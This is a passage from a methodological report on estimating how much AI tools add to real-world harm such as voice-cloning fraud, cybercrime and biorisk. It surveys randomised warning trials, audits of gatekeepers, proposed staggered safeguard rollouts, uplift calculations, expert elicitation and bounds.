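Researchers who study an outage or a ban have to accept whatever change in access it causes, but those who randomise protection can choose the change themselves. It would be unethical to give a voice-cloning tool to half of a group of fraudsters, but a company can randomly give half of its users a warning, an identity check or a new safeguard, and measure how far misuse falls. Criminologists have run experiments of this kind online for more than a decade.

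### Warnings on decoy websites and computers

In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether warnings deter people from looking for sexual abuse imagery of children. They could not offer such imagery, so they used a legal stand-in, "barely legal" pornography, whose adult performers look younger than they are. They had a functioning fitness website for men built and advertised a fake pornography site on it. When someone clicked on the advertisement, software randomly either sent them straight to the fake site's entrance page or showed them one of four warnings first. Anyone who then clicked "enter" saw only a maintenance notice.

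Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter. In the four warned groups, between 48 and 62 percent did. The most effective messages stated that police can trace internet addresses or that the material may be illegal.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a second trial that came closer to a real offence. The fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman, and the warning stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Of the visitors who saw no warning, 60 percent tried to enter the site, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the warning alone and 38 percent of those who saw it with an animation.

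Part of this effect may come from the interruption rather than the message. Warned visitors could turn back at the warning or at the entrance page, while the others could turn back only at the entrance page. If a blank page with a "continue" button had turned away 28 percent of those who would otherwise have entered, the interruption alone would explain the whole effect of the text warning. Showing such a page to the control group would isolate the effect of the message.

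The group sizes are also oddly uneven, with 102 people in the control group and 177 and 249 in the two warned groups. Prichard and colleagues attribute this to their randomisation software. But if every visitor had the same chance of joining each group, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a trillion trials. Unequal chances would not bias the comparison, but it could be biased if some records went missing after assignment.

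Warnings have worked less well on hackers. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with decoy computers, one with 86 computers and 1,058 break-ins and the other with 502 computers and 3,768 break-ins. Some of the computers showed intruders a banner stating that the system was monitored and that unauthorised use could lead to prosecution. The banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or return less often. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programmes, rates such banners "ineffective", based on three trials, and the website warnings "effective".

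The difference may be partly because many intruders are automated programs, which don't read warnings. If four fifths of break-ins are automated, a banner that drives away half of the human intruders ends only a tenth of all break-ins. A trial of warnings to AI users would have the same problem if many of the suspicious accounts belonged to bots.

### Police advertisements that nobody randomised

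The British police advertisements aimed at people searching for attack-for-hire services were not randomised, though they are often mentioned alongside these trials. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, inferred an effect because attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets kept rising. The researchers counted attacks with their own decoy servers instead of relying on advertisement clicks, which is a strength of the study.

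However, the police were also visiting potential offenders at home in the same period, as Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) point out in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*. They evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries by comparing each country with others that had no campaign. Attacks rose by 30 percent during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese one. The other five had no statistically significant effect.

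These results are only weak evidence that the advertisements don't work, because the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Judging by its standard errors, it could reliably detect only falls of at least 20 percent in the most precise comparison and 44 percent in the least precise. Many attacks also come from abroad, where nobody saw the advertisements. In the records of one attack service, 48 percent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, a campaign that deterred a third of Dutch attackers would reduce attacks on the country by only 16 percent.

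Police could learn more from the same budget by randomly choosing the weeks in which the advertisements run. Home visits and school holidays would then fall about equally often in weeks with and without advertisements. This would work only if an advertisement's effect wore off quickly, since people deterred in one week might otherwise stay away in the next.

### Testing the gatekeepers

Researchers can also randomise what a company sees to test how well it keeps criminals out. The best-known example concerns shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the owner of stolen money. International rules require the firms that set them up to check each customer's identity. Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 such firms in 180 countries, asking for an anonymous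 company. They randomly varied the customer's profile, so that some customers came from a rich country with little corruption and others had a profile that suggested terrorist financing.

In nearly half of the replies, firms did not demand proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. The table shows how firms outside the United States treated two of the profiles.

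| Response | Low-risk customer (1,118 emails) | Terrorism-risk customer (425 emails) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 58.1% |
| Refusal | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Offer, no identification required | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| Offer, some identification required | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Offer, proper identification required | 18.9% | 15.3% |

Whether the firms were more careful with the riskier customer depends on the denominator. Offers with proper checks fell from 19 to 15 percent of all emails but rose from 43 to 48 percent of offers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) use the first measure when they write, in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, that compliance declined. For someone worried about terrorism, the most useful figure is the share of emails that led to an offer without any identification, which fell by more than a third.

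The same team later asked banks around the world for corporate accounts. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all.

Auditors have begun to test AI companies in a similar way, though without randomising the customer. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that testers could easily use those four products to clone a voice from publicly available audio, and that no technical check required the speaker's consent. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) asked three platforms for images of the candidates every week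 for three months and found that the platforms took fundamentally different approaches to moderation.

In a randomised version, auditors could open several hundred accounts with voice-cloning companies, using recordings of consenting volunteers. They would vary at random whether the customer pays by prepaid card, whether the recording appears to come from a phone call, and whether the customer claims to be the speaker. They would then measure how often, and how quickly, each company makes the clone, asks for proof of consent or closes the account. Comparing the results would show which warning signs each company acts on. Unlike a test of a model's answers, the audit would cover the whole service, from registration to suspension. It would measure how easily a fraudster could get the tool, but not how many fraudsters try or how much they steal with it.

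### How an AI company could run the trial

No AI company appears to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that randomised a safeguard and counted later misuse. Developers usually evaluate safeguards as described in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by measuring how much effort testers need to get past them. The nearest published experiment uses AI to correct bad behaviour instead of protecting AI from misuse. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven Reddit communities and invited people who had posted toxic comments to talk to a chatbot. The experiment had 893 participants.

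Suppose the maker of a popular voice-cloning tool in the invented country develops a consent check. The speaker must read out a random sentence before the tool will clone the voice, and staff review doubtful cases. For the first year the company has enough reviewers for only half of its accounts. It could proceed as follows:

1. Link accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device, and treat each linked set as one customer.
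2. Draw lots to decide which half of the customers gets the check first.
3. Publish the outcome in advance, for example the number of customers connected to at least one reported grandparent fraud within the year.
4. Take the outcome from an independent source. Banks and phone companies know which payment accounts and phone numbers victims have reported. A trusted outsider can match these with the company's customers without knowing who had the check.
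5. Extend the check to the other half after a year, and see whether the gap between the halves closes.

The trial would need many fraudsters. If 300 of the country's 600 AI-using fraudsters use the tool, about 150 fall into each half of the trial. Each defrauds three people a year, and one victim in five notices and reports the fraud, so about 73 fraudsters in the unprotected half would come to the banks' attention. The company could then reliably detect only a fall of about 40 percent or more. To detect a fall of 20 percent, it would have to pool results from about five such countries.

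### What to count, and whom

Blocked requests are a poor outcome measure, even though the company already has the data. The half without the check has no blocks to compare with, and a higher count can mean better detection, more attempts or one frustrated user who tries ten times. A fraudster who sees the check and gives up, which is the result the company wants, adds nothing to the count. The company's own misuse detector is also a poor outcome measure if the safeguard relies on the same detector, because users who learn to word their requests innocently would get past the safeguard and also go uncounted.

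Independent reports avoid this but have their own weakness. If the check leads fraudsters to register with false phone numbers, the outsider will leave more of them unmatched in the protected half than in the other half, and the check will look more effective than it is.

Randomising accounts can also mislead because one person can open several. Suppose the check stops 45 of the 150 fraudsters in the protected half, and all 45 keep opening new, unlinked accounts until they get one without the check. The protected half now contains 105 fraudsters and the other half 195. The company would report a fall of 46 percent, although every fraudster is still cloning voices. The simplest remedy is to apply the check to every account opened after the trial begins and randomise only older accounts. Fraudsters could then escape the check only by buying or stealing an old account.

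They could also leave for a rival. If 30 of the 45 do so and carry on as before, the company sees 30 percent fewer fraudsters on its service, but the number of fraudsters in that half has fallen by only 10 percent. Watching the largest competitor may not reveal this. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* reports that after police seized attack-for-hire sites in December 2022, the recovery came from many smaller services. Bank reports cover fraud committed with any tool, so the company can use them to correct the error as long as the fraudster keeps the same phone number or payment account.

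Randomising regions instead of customers would solve more of these problems, since police could count all grandparent frauds in each region, whatever tool the caller used. But detecting even the complete loss of the most popular tool would require about 12,000 frauds in each group, and that many would take nine years to occur in half of the invented country. Calls across regional borders would make the difference even harder to detect.

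### Whether it is fair to make some people wait

The people at risk in the unprotected half are again grandparents who never agreed to take part. Unlike in the forbidden trial, the company does not increase their risk, provided it introduces the check as fast as it would have anyway. If there are only enough reviewers for half of the accounts, some have to wait, and choosing at random is at least as fair as starting with the largest customers.

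The argument fails if the company could protect everyone at once and holds back only to create a control group. A company that strongly believes its safeguard works cannot justify the delay to the people defrauded in the meantime. The 150 fraudsters in the unprotected half commit 450 frauds a year. If the check would have prevented 30 percent of them, the delay costs 135 victims about \$740,000.

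Even when capacity is limited, checking accounts in random order would probably prevent less fraud than starting with the most suspicious ones, if the company knows which those are. The company can check those first and draw lots among the rest, but the result will then apply only to less suspicious accounts. An independent board should also examine the data during the year and, if the check clearly works, move reviewers to the remaining accounts that need them most.

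Staff who discover a planned crime during the trial must close the account and, where the law requires it, report the user, whichever half the user is in. This makes the halves more alike and the measured effect smaller, but staff must not let a fraud go ahead for the sake of better data. A company cannot leave any group without its blocks on sexual abuse imagery. It could still block every such request and show a randomly chosen half of the users who make them a warning or an offer of help, then compare how many in each half try again. Even a short delay in applying safeguards against mass-casualty attacks could be catastrophic, and such attacks are too rare for a trial to detect any difference.

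Deception is a separate problem. According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, ethics codes allow it only when no honest method is feasible, and require researchers to explain the deception afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. Online, participants can close the page before they see the explanation. Prichard and colleagues observed visitors without their consent. An ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers argued that it served the public, carried a low risk of distress and protected anonymity. The site never accepted an image, so they observed no illegal behaviour and had no crimes to report.

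Findley and colleagues defend their audits of banks by appealing to the public good and to the value of "studying up", or holding the powerful to account. That defence is stronger for auditing a large AI company than for auditing a small firm whose staff spend hours on fictitious customers. Phasing in a safeguard requires little deception, since the company can announce that it is introducing the safeguard gradually and studying the results.

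### How much a safeguard's effect reveals about uplift

If a safeguard does nothing except take the tool away from some misusers, the resulting fall in harm is part of the tool's misuse uplift. The company can then estimate the rest:

uplift per misuser = fall in harm ÷ number of misusers who lost the tool

Suppose the fraudsters in the unprotected half commit 450 frauds and those in the protected half 420, counting frauds with any tool. If the check stopped 60 people from cloning voices, it prevented an average of half a fraud per person stopped. If that average applied to all 300 fraudsters among the customers, the tool's uplift over rival tools would be 150 frauds a year. However, a gap of 30 frauds would be weak evidence of an effect in a trial of this size, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about 60.

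The calculation also assumes that the fraudsters who got past the check gain as much from the tool as those the check stopped. They may gain more, since people who depend on a tool try harder to keep it.

Warnings are less suitable than quiet blocks for measuring uplift. Suppose a fraudster cheats three people a year with AI and would cheat two without it. If a block takes the tool away, the number of victims falls by one, which is the uplift. If a warning about the police frightens the same fraudster into giving up crime, the number falls by three. The warning is the better safeguard, but treating its whole effect as uplift would attribute to AI two frauds that would have happened without it.

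## Combining partial evidence into one estimate

Each of the methods so far measures at most some of the steps between an AI tool and a victim's loss. Interviews with fraudsters may show how many more calls they make with AI, and tests on consenting volunteers may show how often a cloned voice fools someone. To estimate total harm, an investigator has to combine such findings, fill the gaps with judgement, and work out how uncertain the result is.

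### Multiplying ranges

AI's effect on total harm is the product of its effects on the four links: offenders, attempts per offender, chance of success and loss per success. Each effect is a multiplier, so 1.3 on offenders means 30 percent more offenders than there would be without AI. Suppose an investigator in the invented country doesn't know the true multipliers and gives each one a 90 percent range, which should have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

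| Link | 90% range for AI's multiplier | Middle of the range | Share of the total's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1.140 | 12% |
| Attempts per offender | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.265 | 39% |
| Chance of success | 0.9 to 1.4 | 1.122 | 34% |
| Loss per success | 0.9 to 1.2 | 1.039 | 15% |

Two of the ranges start below 1 because the banks' AI may help more than the fraudsters' AI hurts.

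Multiplying the four low ends and the four high ends gives a range from 0.81 to 3.49. If the links are unrelated, that range is too wide, because AI's effect is unlikely to be extreme on all four at once. The chance that all four multipliers exceed their high ends would be one in 160,000.

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the four values and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90 percent of the products is the range for the total. The investigator must also decide how likely each value within a range is. Investigators often use a log-normal distribution for multipliers, in which the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve. The multiplier then cannot be negative, and it is as likely to be less than half its median as more than double.

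With log-normal ranges and unrelated links, the investigator can skip the simulation:

middle of a range = √(low × high)

half-width of a range, w = ½ × ln(high ÷ low)

half-width of the total, W = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

The middle values multiply to 1.68, and W is 0.377. Dividing and multiplying 1.68 by e^0.377 gives a range from 1.15 to 2.45. The investigator's best estimate is that AI raised fraud losses by about 70 percent, but the rise could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 145 percent.

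Dividing actual losses of \$14.52 million a year by the multiplier gives the losses without AI. The difference is the estimated misuse uplift, \$5.9 million, with a range from \$1.9 million to \$8.6 million. This range includes the true figure of \$4.52 million.

The last column of the table shows where better data would help most. Learning that the multiplier for attempts is exactly its middle value would narrow the total to between 1.25 and 2.26. Learning the same about the multiplier for offenders would hardly help, leaving a range of 1.18 to 2.40. The investigator should therefore spend the next month asking fraudsters about their calls rather than estimating how many fraudsters there are.

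### When the links move together

The links are probably related. If voice cloning works better than the investigator thinks, it may attract more offenders, convince more victims and get more money from each. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair of multipliers, the total ranges from 0.94 to 3.01, and the chance that AI reduced fraud rises from about 1 percent to 7 percent. If the links were perfectly correlated, the range would be 0.81 to 3.49, the same as multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together.

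Links can also be negatively correlated. Fraudsters who automate their calls may make more attempts but reach less promising victims, which lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds. A correlation of −0.5 between those two links, with the others uncorrelated, narrows the range to between 1.25 and 2.27.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. One reason for assuming it is that the number of correlations to estimate grows quickly, from six pairs with four links to 45 with ten. An investigator who cannot estimate the correlations can at least publish the total under several assumptions about them.

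### A chain with much wider ranges

Righetti used a chain of six factors to estimate that AI coaching could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The 90 percent ranges are 0.02 to 1.4 percent without coaching and 0.15 to 13 percent with it, far wider than in the fraud example.

Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about the share of capable people who would try. For biologists with laboratory doctorates, Righetti put it at 0.3 per million a year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. Public records are of little help in estimating this share. They contain about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend such an attack.

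The overlap between the two ranges for the yearly risk does not mean AI may make no difference, because both ranges depend on the same unknown share of people who would try. If that share is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, both risks fall tenfold and AI still multiplies the risk by nearly seven. An investigator may therefore know the ratio much better than the amount of harm. The same applies to cybercrime, where a 20 percent rise would add \$20 billion or \$200 billion a year, depending on which end of the baseline range from Lukosiute and colleagues is right.

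### Getting numbers from experts

When nobody has measured a link, investigators usually ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. Biological attacks have no database of incidents comparable to what exists for cyberattacks, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, so experts must reason about attacks that never happened.

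The Delphi method reduces the risk that the most senior or most talkative person will sway everyone else, as can happen in an ordinary meeting. Experts first answer alone and give their reasons. They then see the other answers without names and may revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Some versions add a discussion.

Murray and colleagues, at the risk research organisation SaferAI, used two rounds of expert estimates for their model of ransomware attacks on small companies, one of their nine cyberattack models. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

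Murray and colleagues combined the experts' answers by picking one expert at random in each simulation run and drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This preserves some of the correlation between the factors, because an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot may give high values for all of them.

This model required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight models. They compared the simulated experts with the human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the human estimates of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

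In two of the nine models, the simulated experts' estimates also misleadingly made the AI of 2025 appear to reduce expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their ranges being narrower than the baseline's. Narrower ranges lower the average because they give less weight to very large losses. For example, if the loss from an attack has a median of \$1 million and a log-normal range from \$0.1 million to \$10 million, the average is \$2.7 million. Narrowing the range to between \$0.5 million and \$2 million cuts the average by more than half, to \$1.1 million, even though the median is unchanged.

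Large panels have a different weakness, which is that they can produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds. The panel estimated a 21.5 percent chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or \$100 billion in losses, within five years. The 95 percent interval, from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes the panel's average opinion, and adding experts would narrow it even if they all made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

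### Checking the experts

Investigators can test experts on questions to which only the investigators know the answers. Cooke's method, one of several that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends, gives more weight to experts who do well on these tests. Suppose two experts each give 90 percent ranges for 20 past fraud statistics. The first expert's ranges contain 18 of the true values, as they should. The second expert's contain only 12, and a well-calibrated expert would do this badly less than once in 2,000 tests. If the first expert now estimates that AI multiplies fraud attempts by 1.2 and the second estimates 1.8, equal weights give a combined estimate of 1.5, while giving the first expert 80 percent of the weight lowers it to 1.32.

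The score also rewards narrow ranges, because a range as wide as "between zero and a billion" is always correct but too vague to be useful. But an expert who knows past fraud statistics well may still be a poor judge of what AI will change.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested forecasts of biological risk in this way. In its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The panel's 22 superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers.

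The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Their forecast for that case was 1.5 percent, yet when the institute surveyed a new panel later that year, the median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The new panel was made up of different people, and some may not have known about o3's result or may have doubted that the test mattered. Either way, it would be a mistake to read the 1.5 percent as the risk once AI passed the test.

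Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this second survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial of novices. The 30 superforecasters expected 8 percent of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 16 percent with it. The 17 virologists expected 30 and 40 percent. The actual figures were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it, so both groups' predictions were too high, the virologists' by much more. Forecasters thus underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test but overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

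After learning the results, 65 of the 77 participants answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the forecasts moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this convergence as growing consensus, but the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have followed the group.

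Even the forecasters with the best scores disagreed about outbreaks. Before the results came out, the 15 people who did best on 12 questions with known answers gave a median forecast of 0.18 percent, but the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent. Skill at predicting a laboratory trial may be a poor guide to skill at predicting epidemics, and nobody has enough outcomes to score epidemic forecasts.

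### Do numbers make guesses look like measurements?

Critics object that a figure such as "1.0 percent a year" looks like a measurement even when it is calculated from guesses. Readers remember the number without its range. Adding detail can make this worse, because a model with 50 guessed inputs looks more scientific than one with five. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants had this worry, and that small changes in assumptions can considerably change a model's conclusions. Nobody can check the final figure either, because the catastrophes these models describe have not happened.

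Defenders reply that companies make these guesses anyway. A company that releases a model because the added risk seems "acceptable" has assumed something about how many people would misuse it and how often they would succeed. If the company writes these assumptions down, others can challenge them one by one. Murray and colleagues give this reason for publishing their numbers.

This reply justifies publishing the inputs and ranges, but not quoting the middle value alone. Whether a range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the invented country's government would act if AI added more than \$1 million of grandparent fraud a year. The investigator's range of \$1.9 million to \$8.6 million is entirely above that limit, so the government does not need to wait for a better estimate. If the limit were \$6 million, the range would include values on both sides of it, and the government should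 not treat the \$5.9 million figure as enough to decide.

Rough models can also help to rank safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of damage in dollars and still rank the same safeguard as preventing the most. Investigators can also test some links separately, as in the laboratory trial, even when they cannot test the total effect.

### When agreement between methods counts

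Triangulation means estimating the same thing by several methods and comparing the answers. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Averaging three methods that are each typically off by 30 percent reduces the typical error to about 17 percent if their errors are unrelated, but doesn't reduce it at all if they share the same error.

Suppose a television documentary about voice cloning appears in the invented country. Fraudsters clone no more voices than before, but more victims suspect a clone, tell the police and the survey about it, and give journalists more cases to report. Over the next year, police record 50 percent more AI frauds, newspapers print twice as many stories about them, and the share of surveyed fraud victims who mention AI rises from 12 to 18 percent. An investigator might wrongly conclude that three sources confirm a rise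 in voice cloning.

A better check would be a source that publicity affects less. The investigator could ask specialists to examine a random sample of recorded scam calls from both years, or use bank data to compare each year's losses from grandparent fraud, whether or not anyone mentioned AI. These sources have their own errors, such as clones that specialists miss, but a documentary would not push them in the same direction.

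Expert estimates can also agree without being independent. Righetti's baseline of 0.15 percent is not independent of the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3 percent, because Righetti is also an author of the Institute's study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and used its survey to help choose and check the inputs of the chain. Eleven reviewers of his report gave a median estimate of 0.1 percent, but they had seen his model. Righetti's and the Institute's baselines also cover different events, since Righetti counted only attacks by lone actors and included epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths.

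Language models that play experts are even less independent, because they learned from the same published material. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions an earlier test in which the models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's ratings and were biased upwards.

Disagreement between estimates can also be useful, because the investigator can look for the reason. If AI increased fraud by 30 percent in estimates based on bank losses but by 80 percent in estimates based on fraudsters' own reports, perhaps the fraudsters who used AI took victims from other fraudsters, which their reports would not reveal.

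### Bounds

A 90 percent range depends on judgements about how likely different values are. A bound is the range of answers that the data allow. It needs fewer assumptions, and the investigator can narrow it only by adding another assumption and stating it.

Suppose investigators study a random sample of the country's 2,640 successful grandparent frauds. The fraudster used AI in 70 percent of them and did not in 20 percent, and in the remaining 10 percent the investigators could not tell. Even if every unclear case involved AI and no AI user would have succeeded without it, AI added at most 80 percent of the frauds, or 2,112. Further assumptions narrow the answer:

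| Assumption added at each step | Frauds that AI added |
|---|---|
| Frauds committed without AI would have happened anyway | at most 2,112 |
| AI did not prevent more frauds than it caused | 0 to 2,112 |
| Without AI, the number of frauds would have stayed within 10% of its earlier level of 2,000 | 440 to 840 |

These figures leave out sampling error. The range in the first row is too wide to guide most decisions, but readers who reject the later assumptions can still use it. The assumption added in the third row narrows the range most, and it concerns how much fraud would have changed for other reasons. The investigator can support it with records from before AI and with trends in similar offences that AI does not help. That support weakens every year, because the records from before AI get older and offenders use AI for more kinds of crime.

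Showing that AI has caused harm requires a lower bound above zero, while a regulator who wants to guarantee that harm stays below a limit needs an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current risk models cover only a few scenarios and may therefore work more like lower bounds. For instance, a model that adds up the harm from nine types of cyberattack leaves out any harm from other types.

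### What a published estimate should state

Gupta and colleagues ask uplift studies to specify in advance who the users are, what they could do without the model, which threats the study covers and what result would count as material. An estimate of real-world harm needs those details and several more:

- The estimand, including which AI is removed, who loses it, what they would use instead, and the outcome, place and period.
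- The range for each link, and whether it comes from an experiment, from records or from someone's judgement.
- How the links are assumed to be related, and how the total changes under other assumptions.
- The link that contributes most to the uncertainty.
- The known errors of each source, their likely direction, and any that several sources share.
- A bound that does not depend on untestable assumptions, even if it is wide.
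- The date of the evidence and the AI models it covers, along with any development that would make the estimate obsolete.
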